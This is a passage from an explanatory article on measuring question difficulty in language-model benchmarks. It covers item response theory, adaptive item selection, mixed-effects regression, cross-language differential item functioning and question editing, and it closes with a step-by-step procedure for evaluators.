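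These figures would hold if each model's expected accuracy were known. A measured score also depends on chance, so Sun and colleagues add a margin to account for the finite number of responses. For ScienceQA, with 4,241 items and four responses per item from each model, the margin is about 2.1 points at 95% confidence, which raises the limit from 8.9 to about 11 points.

The main weakness in applying the theorem is that *L* differs between pairs of models and has to be estimated. Two models with similar strengths have a small *L*, so even a badly matched benchmark compares them fairly. For models A and B, whose gap changes by 30 points between easy and hard items, *L* would be 0.3 if the gap changed steadily across the difficulty scale.

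The theorem also conflicts with the 1PL formula used to estimate difficulty. Under that formula, a model with higher ability is more likely to answer each item correctly, so no mix of items could reverse its lead. Rankings can reverse only to the extent that real models depart from the formula, as A and B do.

### Twenty-five benchmarks compared with a uniform target

Sun and colleagues calculated the distance from a uniform target for 25 benchmarks and found that ten had a distance of at least 0.10. The table shows six of the 25, along with the largest possible distortion for each if *L* is 0.5.

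| Benchmark | Subject | Distance | Largest distortion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | School science | 0.178 | 8.9 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 0.164 | 8.2 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 0.157 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro-Biology | Biology | 0.125 | 6.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.080 | 4.0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research with code | 0.036 | 1.8 |

Most of the 25 benchmarks test mathematics, coding, logic or other skills rather than factual recall. The science and medical sets require some knowledge, but none resembles SimpleQA, so the survey does not show how unevenly difficulty is distributed within closed-book factual benchmarks.

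A large distance from the uniform target is a fault only if that target is the right one. Sun and colleagues justify it as a default for evaluators who don't know at which difficulties two models differ, because it is then the only target that always preserves the models' average gap across the difficulty scale. They accept that an evaluator who knows the intended use should choose another target. For example, someone building a system for common questions would want mostly easy items.

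The distance also depends on the easiest and hardest items, because they set the ends of the scale. In the four-item example, removing the item at 1 makes 0.3 the new maximum, so the remaining difficulties are rescaled to 0, 0.33 and 1. The distance from uniform falls from 0.21 to 0.17, although the remaining questions are the same. Each benchmark also has its own scale, so a difficulty of 0.8 on ScienceQA cannot be compared with 0.8 on MedQA.

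Changing the mix of question difficulties improved model rankings in one test. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, Sun and colleagues selected items whose difficulties were close to uniform. They then compared the ranking of 12 models on those items with the models' ranking by average score on the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 with the full benchmarks to 0.930 with the selected items, while random selections of the same size gave 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight benchmarks did not improve.

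The spread of difficulty also affects whether a benchmark can detect progress. If it has no items between two levels of difficulty, a model can improve within that range without its score changing. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of their difficulty scale. Most of these were small, but HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, had one covering 16.5%.

### Choosing items to suit the model

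Hofmann and colleagues use difficulty estimates to give each model different items, as some computerized school tests do for pupils. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, starts by fitting the 2PL formula to existing results. It then tests a new model one item at a time, updates the model's estimated ability after each response, and chooses the remaining item that is most informative at that ability. The measure of an item's usefulness is its Fisher information:

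*I* = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

For a given discrimination, an item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the discrimination, *a*, is 1, the information is 0.25 for such an item and 0.0475 for one that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly, so the harder item gives about five times as much information.

The researchers fitted the formula to 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They then tested six other open models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. They judged validity by using results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests a similar skill, then counting how many places the prediction was off. They also measured how much the results fluctuated from one point in training to the next, and lower values are better on both measures.

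| Method | Rank error, 100 items | Fluctuation, 100 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Fluid Benchmarking reduces rank error mostly by replacing accuracy with IRT ability, and it reduces fluctuation mostly by selecting items adaptively. With 500 items, IRT ability estimated from randomly selected items predicts ranks almost as well as the full method. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful when the budget allows only a few items.

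Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer questions with known labelling errors, averaging 0.01 per 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Items with wrong gold answers tend to have low discrimination, so the method rarely selects them.

The method cannot distinguish the difficulty of items that none of the original 102 models solved, because they all receive about the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger new model would quickly reach those items, and the test would then have little basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the formula regularly with newer models.

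Adaptive selection also cannot make up for a lack of suitable questions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) applied the 2PL formula to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set written by experts, using responses from 29 models. The questions measured models of moderate ability well, but precision fell substantially for the strongest models.

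Evaluators also have to report ability instead of accuracy, because a strong model given hard items and a weak model given easy ones may both answer about half correctly.

### Whether the estimates hold for other models

An item's estimated difficulty applies to the models used to estimate it and may not hold for others. Sun and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of their 12 models in turn and estimating the difficulties again. The average correlation between the new and original estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. Because each new estimate still used 11 of the original models, the test shows that no single model determined the results, but not that a different group of models would give the same ones.

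Kordi and colleagues tested their difficulty estimates on models they had not used to produce them. They used the 1PL formula and results from more than 4,000 models to divide each of six datasets into ten groups of increasing difficulty. The accuracy of newer Qwen3 models fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. This is good evidence that broad levels of difficulty carry over to new models, but it does not show that the estimate for each item does.

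Thousands of models may also provide much less independent evidence than one would expect, because many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few originals and may make the same mistakes. Hofmann and colleagues excluded such versions because clusters of similar models could distort the estimates, which is one reason they had only 102 models.

Adversarial selection creates a similar problem. SimpleQA's questions would look harder if their difficulty were estimated mostly from the models used to select them, and related models, than if it were estimated from a more varied group.

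### Items that are hard for one model and easy for another

Both the 1PL and the 2PL formula imply that a model with higher ability is more likely to answer each item correctly. This does not hold for models with different strengths. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, for example, some models did better than others on science but worse on art and sports.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relax the rule with a latent space item response model (LSIRM). This places every language model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them, *d*, from the 1PL formula:

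log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b* − *d*

Suppose two models have the same ability and *θ* − *b* is 1 for an item. One, at a distance of 0.5 from the item, has a 62% chance of answering it correctly, and the other, at a distance of 2, has a 27% chance. The program estimates the positions from the responses, without information about subjects or skills, so researchers have to work out afterwards what nearby items have in common.

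The team applied LSIRM to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mainly reasoning tasks. Items that LSIRM placed near each other often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". In a logic task called Web of Lies, one model was right on all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer was "No". Another model did the reverse, so no single scale of difficulty can describe both models.

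Luo and colleagues also compare a version of Phi-3 mini, which answered 3,253 items correctly, with a DeepSeek model, which answered 3,239 correctly. Only one of the two was correct on 2,158 items, or 37%. This is weaker evidence of different abilities than it seems, because two models with identical abilities would differ on about 49% of the items if each had a 56% chance of answering any item correctly and their errors were independent.

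A better test of the map is to predict responses left out of the fit. The researchers held out some responses from 100 models and first predicted them from each model's results for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.112 to 0.105. The improvement is small but appeared in all ten versions of the test, so the map captures some real differences between models.

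Allowing for such differences can greatly change a ranking. When Luo and colleagues adjusted for each model's estimated tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These are extreme examples; the median model moved 61 places.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. A separate test with 18 models compared rankings based on option labels, such as "A", with a ranking based on the text of the options. Removing the models' estimated tendencies to choose particular labels lowered the rank correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.90.

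A model's preference for "Yes" or "A" has little effect on its answers to short factual questions with many possible answers. But knowledge of particular subjects, languages or periods could produce similar patterns. An evaluator could look for them by applying LSIRM to a factual benchmark and checking whether the items it places close together share a topic.

### What makes an item hard

A difficulty estimate does not explain why models fail an item. Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates with several properties that people use to judge difficulty, and most of the correlations were weak or inconsistent. Longer answers went with harder items in MATH, a set of competition problems (correlation 0.56), but with easier items in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). The correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty was 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. School grade level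 was also a poor guide to difficulty for models.

Most of these datasets test reasoning, so the relationships could still be stronger for factual recall, where properties such as entity popularity may matter more. To find possible explanations of difficulty, *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) gives a language model groups of harder and easier questions and asks it to suggest how they differ.

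A wrong gold answer can also make a question look difficult. If all the models fail a question, its estimated difficulty will be high whether the fact is obscure, or the gold answer is too exact or wrong. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone and has to read the question and check its source.

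## Testing for confounds question by question

After removing questions with wrong gold answers, an evaluator can test which properties of the remaining questions explain a gap in accuracy. The simplest method is to group the questions by a shared property and compare accuracy within each group. For a stronger test, the evaluator can adjust for several properties at once, look for questions that favour one group of models, or edit a question and ask it again. These methods take more data or more work, but they rule out more alternative explanations.

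### Sorting and reweighting

Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of questions about rare facts and 70% of questions about common ones. On benchmark A, where 80% of the questions concern rare facts, it scores 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30%. On benchmark B, where 20% of the questions concern rare facts, it scores 60%.

To test whether rarity explains the 30-point gap, the evaluator groups the questions by rarity (stratifying), then calculates what the model would score if both benchmarks had the same mix of rare and common facts (reweighting). With equal shares of each, the model would score 45% on both benchmarks, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap.

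Benchmark C has the same mix as B, but the model does better on both kinds of question.

| Benchmark | Share of rare facts | Accuracy, rare | Accuracy, common | Score | Score at an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 80% | 70% | 55% |

The model scores 40 points higher on C than on A. When both have the same even mix, the gap is 10 points, so rarity explains 30 of the 40 points and something else must explain the other 10. The gap would be 10 points at any shared mix, because the model scores 10 points higher on C in both groups. If the gap differed between groups, the amount left unexplained by rarity would depend on the mix.

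Reweighting assumes that questions in the same group are alike in both benchmarks. If "rare" means fewer than 100 relevant documents, rare facts might typically have 5 documents in one benchmark and 80 in the other. Narrower groups reduce this problem but soon contain too few questions. Dividing six properties into three levels each gives 3⁶ = 729 groups, and the four-benchmark study had only 1,047 questions from FACTS Parametric.

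Reweighting also makes the score less certain when a group contains few questions. If only 20 of 1,000 questions concern rare facts, the margin of error for the model in this example rises from about 3 points for the original score to about 9 points at an even mix, because those 20 questions then determine half of the score. Reweighting cannot correct for a benchmark that has no questions about rare facts.

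### Adjusting for several properties at once

Regression avoids dividing the questions into tiny groups by assuming that the effects of different properties add up. For one model's response to one question, the formula is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *θ* + *γ* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *u*

As in the 1PL formula, *P* is the probability of a correct answer and *θ* is the model's ability. The benchmark effect, *γ*, is how much easier the questions in one benchmark are than those in a reference benchmark, after allowing for everything else in the formula. Each *x* is a measured property of the question, such as its length, and the matching *β* is the effect of that property.

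The last term, *u*, is the question's own deviation. Two questions with identical measured properties can still differ in difficulty, and the program models these differences with a bell curve. The formula is a mixed-effects model because it combines fixed effects, such as *β*, with random ones, such as *u*.

Leaving out *u* would make the results look more certain than they are. Five models that each answer 1,000 questions produce 5,000 responses, but if a question is about an obscure river, several of the models will probably get it wrong. Without *u*, the regression counts each of those failures as separate evidence that, for example, long questions are hard.

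To see whether a question property explains a gap, the evaluator fits the regression with and without it and compares the benchmark effects. The scores of 30% on A and 70% on C correspond to log-odds of −0.85 and 0.85. With no question properties in the formula, and ignoring *u* for simplicity, the benchmark effect of C relative to A is therefore 1.69. Adding rarity reduces this effect to 0.54 and reduces the effect of B relative to A from 1.25 to 0.

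If adding a property shrinks the benchmark effect to almost nothing, this suggests that the property explains the gap, although something else that varies with it could also be the cause. If the effect hardly changes, the property is probably not the explanation, or the evaluator has measured it badly. The effect can also grow, for example when the facts in the harder benchmark are more common, which had partly hidden how hard its questions are in other ways.

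A remaining effect near zero does not show that the gap has disappeared if the margin of error is large. For example, an estimate of 0.1 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 1.0 is also compatible with an effect of −0.8 or 1.0.

### When a property affects models differently

The formula gives each property the same effect on every model. The evaluator can relax this assumption by adding an interaction, which lets a property's effect differ between models. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions about common facts correctly, and rarity lowers the log-odds by 2 for one model and by 1 for the other. They will then score 24% and 46% on rare facts. An interaction like this can explain a gap between two models on the same benchmark, but a shared effect cannot.

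Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. If rarity lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 88% and another's from 73% to 50%, the second model loses about three times as many percentage points. On the log-odds scale, both models drop by about 1, so there is almost no interaction.

Luo and colleagues added to their formula an interaction term for each combination of model and correct answer, to measure each model's tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers.

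A correction that suits one model can also be too large for another. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, a study of sentences rather than questions. They compared the probabilities language models assign to sentences with people's judgements of how acceptable those sentences are. Sentence length and word frequency strongly affect the probabilities but have little effect on the judgements, so researchers correct for both. SLOR, a common formula for this, applies the same correction to every model.

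Tjuatja and colleagues used data to estimate the best corrections for length and word frequency for each model in the Pythia and OPT families. They found that SLOR corrected too much for both. Larger models needed relatively less correction for frequency because they were better at predicting rare words from context, though all the models still needed some. The size of these corrections may not apply to factual questions, but the finding is a reason to test whether word frequency affects two models equally before subtracting the same amount from both.

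### From calculus tests to language models

This kind of regression comes from educational testing. von Davier (2026), in *The Computational Assessment Stack*, traces it from Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 to the general framework that Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson published in 2004. Fischer's model expresses an item's difficulty, *b*, as a sum:

*b* = *q*₁*η*₁ + *q*₂*η*₂ + …

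Each *η* is the difficulty of one mental operation, and *q* is the number of times the item requires it.

Fischer applied the model to a calculus test with 29 items and eight operations, such as the quotient rule. According to Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, six of the eight operations contributed significantly to difficulty. The difficulties calculated from the operations correlated at 0.87 with those estimated separately for each item.

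The same method can expose a confound. In a study of a university statistics exam, Kubinger expected a question's difficulty to depend on the operations it required, such as checking whether data follow a normal distribution. These operations did not explain the difficulties well enough, and the model fitted only after he added factors unrelated to statistics, such as the length of the question text and the question's position in the exam booklet.

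Fischer's formula has no equivalent of *u*, so it holds only if the listed properties explain difficulty perfectly. Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, call this a strong assumption. They replaced the separate difficulties of 24 questionnaire items with five numbers based on the items' properties. The model then fit significantly worse, even though the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.94. A set of properties can therefore explain most of the variation in difficulty and still fail a strict statistical test.

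With *u* in the model, the item properties don't have to explain difficulty perfectly. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011) showed in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* how to fit such models with a general regression function in R, a free statistics program. The data need one row for each response, listing the test taker, the item and the properties of both. The function cannot estimate discrimination or guessing, so it suits open questions better than multiple-choice ones.

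### These questions or similar ones

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models for AI benchmarks. They distinguish two measures that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the questions that could have appeared in such a set.

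Suppose a model always answers the same 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and fails the other 400. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, because it would answer a slightly different number correctly in another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed-effects model estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than a simple average did, but it relied on more assumptions about the data.

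Like an ordinary margin of error, generalized accuracy does not allow for a different mix of questions, so it does not remove a confound.

The estimated deviations, *u*, also show which questions were hard for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had about the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, two benchmarks matched by such labels could still differ in difficulty for models.

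Mixed-effects models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results differed more between questions on the table task, but answers to the same question were more consistent. The table task therefore has more variation that question properties could explain, despite the same average score.

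None of the three benchmarks has questions that require short factual answers from memory, without options to choose from, so these results show how the method works but not what makes such questions hard.

### Questions that favour one group

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group of test takers than for another group of equal overall ability. Suppose one family of models has an ability of 1 and another has an ability of 0. For an item with a difficulty of 0, the 1PL formula predicts accuracies of 73% and 50%, so a gap of that size is explained by ability and is not evidence of DIF. If the weaker family answers correctly only 27% of the time, the item behaves as though its difficulty were 1 instead of 0 for that family, so the DIF is 1.

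DIF can reveal a problem that the evaluator has not thought to measure, because it does not require a list of question properties. The groups compared can be model families, as in the study of near-tied rankings. Researchers can also use DIF to compare two versions of a test taken by the same models.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses this second approach to look for questions that become unusually hard or easy in translation. The study covers 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, answered by 102 models, and 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages, answered by 103 models. It compares each language with English in four steps:

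1. Fit the 1PL formula to the results in each language separately.
2. Choose the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varies least between languages. These items, called anchors, serve as a common reference.
3. Use the anchors to put the two languages on the same scale, and calculate how far the difficulty of every other item shifts.
4. Test whether each shift is larger than chance would explain.

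The researchers tested about 190 mathematics problems in each language, so about nine per language would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which should keep the average share of false alarms among the flagged problems to about 5%. It sorts the *p*-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × *r*/*m*, where *r* is its position in the list, and flags that problem and all those before it.

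On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the Global MMLU questions showed significant differential item functioning. The share on Global MMLU ranged from 21% to 69% and was highest for Swahili. For the flagged items, the typical shift would change a 50% chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. The models tested all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the leading models may be less sensitive to translation.

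A flagged item shows where two tests differ but not why. The translation may contain a mistake, or the subject may be less familiar in one language. DIF analysis also cannot detect an effect that all the items share. If translation made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and the whole effect would look like lower ability in that language.

These results raise doubts about comparisons that assume a question is equally hard in every language. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption. It tests about 80 models in 13 languages to see whether they recall facts about a local culture better in the local language or in English.

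In Telugu and Nepali, the models' ability was 1.22 lower than in English on questions without cultural content, but only 0.27 lower on questions about the local culture. Zhang and colleagues treat the first gap as a measure of how well the models handle the language. Subtracting it from the second leaves an advantage of 0.95 for recalling local facts in the local language.

Translation could create some of this advantage. The questions without cultural content came from Global-MMLU, whose local-language versions are translated from English. The cultural questions were originally in the local language, and a language model translated them into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers local-language accuracy on the questions without cultural content and English accuracy on the cultural ones, and both effects increase the apparent advantage. Native speakers checked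 the English translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the risk but does not test whether the two versions are equally hard.

### Editing the questions

Sorting, regression and DIF use existing questions, so an unmeasured difference between the questions could always explain the result. Editing a question and testing the same models on both versions avoids much of this problem, because the two versions differ only by the edit.

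*What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, published in October 2026, describes a way to decide what to edit. Its tasks are mathematics problems from GSM8K, logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard and commonsense questions from WinoGrande, all of which test reasoning rather than factual recall. The researchers estimated difficulty from the responses of thousands of models and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to suggest explanations for it. A second model marked which questions fitted each explanation, and the researchers kept those that best predicted difficulty.

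On new questions, the explanations accounted for 37% of the variation in difficulty in GSM8K, 58% in the logic questions and 9% in WinoGrande. A small language model trained to predict difficulty directly from the text reached 36% in GSM8K and 65% in the logic questions, but failed in WinoGrande.

One explanation for why some GSM8K problems were harder than others was that their later calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. This applied to about half of the problems, which were 1.5 units harder on the 1PL scale than the rest. Another explanation was that the gold answer contained an error. This applied to only 1% of the problems, but they were 3.7 units harder, so even a few faulty items can affect a study of what makes questions difficult.

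To test whether the explanations identify causes, the researchers randomly sampled 50 questions and used a language model to change only what each explanation described. One edit added a fourth kind of clothing to a GSM8K problem about someone buying three, and another changed the number of dogs in a problem from four to three. The researchers tested both versions of each question, using 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for the logic questions. They compared accuracy because estimating difficulty again would have required thousands of models.

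| Purpose of the edit | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make harder | GSM8K | 45.0% | 29.8% | 100 of 141 |
| Make harder | Logic | 60.6% | 36.8% | 52 of 67 |
| Make easier | GSM8K | 25.6% | 57.8% | 47 of 51 |
| Make easier | Logic | 36.8% | 65.3% | 47 of 55 |

These effects were large and appeared in most of the models. Memorisation could explain part of the drop after the harder edits, because GSM8K has been public for years and a model that remembers an answer may fail when the numbers change. But it cannot explain why accuracy rose after the easier edits.

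The experiment does not show which part of an edit made the difference. Adding a fourth kind of clothing gives the model one more thing to track, but it also lengthens the question and adds another calculation. The number of edits also overstates the amount of evidence, because many edits changed the same questions in different ways.

Each original question serves as the comparison for its edited version, so the evaluator can ignore questions on which the result stayed the same. Suppose an evaluator adds irrelevant details to 200 questions, and a model's result changes on 55 of them, from right to wrong on 40 and from wrong to right on 15. Accuracy falls by 25/200, or 12.5 percentage points. If the details had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time.

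In a test of factual recall, an evaluator can edit a question's wording, length or syntactic depth, or how specific its answer must be. The fact's rarity is harder to change because it doesn't depend on how the question is written. To test the effect of rarity, an evaluator can use matched pairs of frequent and rare entities, as Zong and colleagues did, or change the training text, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

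Editing questions could help determine whether finer answers are hard because of their granularity or because they are rare, which the four-benchmark study left open. An evaluator could ask for both the city and the country where each of several hundred people was born. Both questions about a person involve the same entity, so entity popularity could not explain a difference in accuracy between them. The country would still be easier to guess and might appear with the person's name in more documents, so the evaluator would also have to measure both effects.

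### Why adjusted results can still mislead

The effects of properties that vary together are difficult to separate. If two properties have a correlation of *r* across the questions, the margin of error for each one's effect is 1/√(1 − *r*²) times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 2.3 times as large, and the evaluator needs about five times as many questions to get the same precision. Choosing questions where the properties don't vary together is more efficient than adding more of the same kind.

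Adjustment can also remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. If finer answers are hard partly because fewer documents contain them, adjusting for the number of documents removes that part of the effect of granularity. The adjusted figure compares fine and coarse answers that are equally frequent, while the unadjusted one includes the effect of frequency, and a reader may need both. Adjusting for rarity causes the same problem when a benchmark is meant to test knowledge of rare facts.

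Estimated difficulty is an especially poor property to adjust for. It is calculated from the same right and wrong answers as the scores, so adjusting for it would make almost any gap between benchmarks disappear without explaining the cause.

A regression can adjust only for what the evaluator has measured. Page views measure popularity imperfectly, so some of the effect of popularity will remain after adjusting for them and may look like a difference between benchmarks.

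Giving each benchmark its own effect, *γ*, avoids the false differences that can arise from combining benchmarks. But if the data come from only a few benchmarks, the estimated effects of the properties may not hold for other benchmarks. One check is to leave out a benchmark, estimate the effects from the rest and see how well those estimates predict accuracy on the one left out.

Models and questions are also less independent than a simple regression assumes. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that some questions remained related even after accounting for the abilities being tested. An evaluator can allow for related questions and families of modified models by adding a random deviation for each group, as the formula already does for each question.

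The more properties an evaluator tests, the more likely one of them will seem to matter by chance. Trying many versions of a regression and reporting the one that fits best causes the same problem. Baghaei and Kubinger therefore advise confirming such a result on an independent sample.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. Write down the claim that the scores should support, and decide which question properties are part of the skill.
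2. Give all the models the same questions and instructions, use the same judge, and record declined questions separately from wrong answers.
3. Check the gold answers, starting with the questions that most of the strong models fail.
4. Measure the suspected properties, compare accuracy within groups of similar questions, and reweight the scores to match the intended use.
5. Fit a mixed-effects regression with and without the properties, and test whether any of them affects some models more than others.
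6. Test for DIF between model families or versions of the benchmark, and read the flagged questions.
7. Edit a new sample of questions to change the property that seems most important. Include rewordings that leave the property unchanged, to show how much any edit affects accuracy.
8. Report the original scores alongside the adjusted ones, and list every property tested, including those that made no difference.
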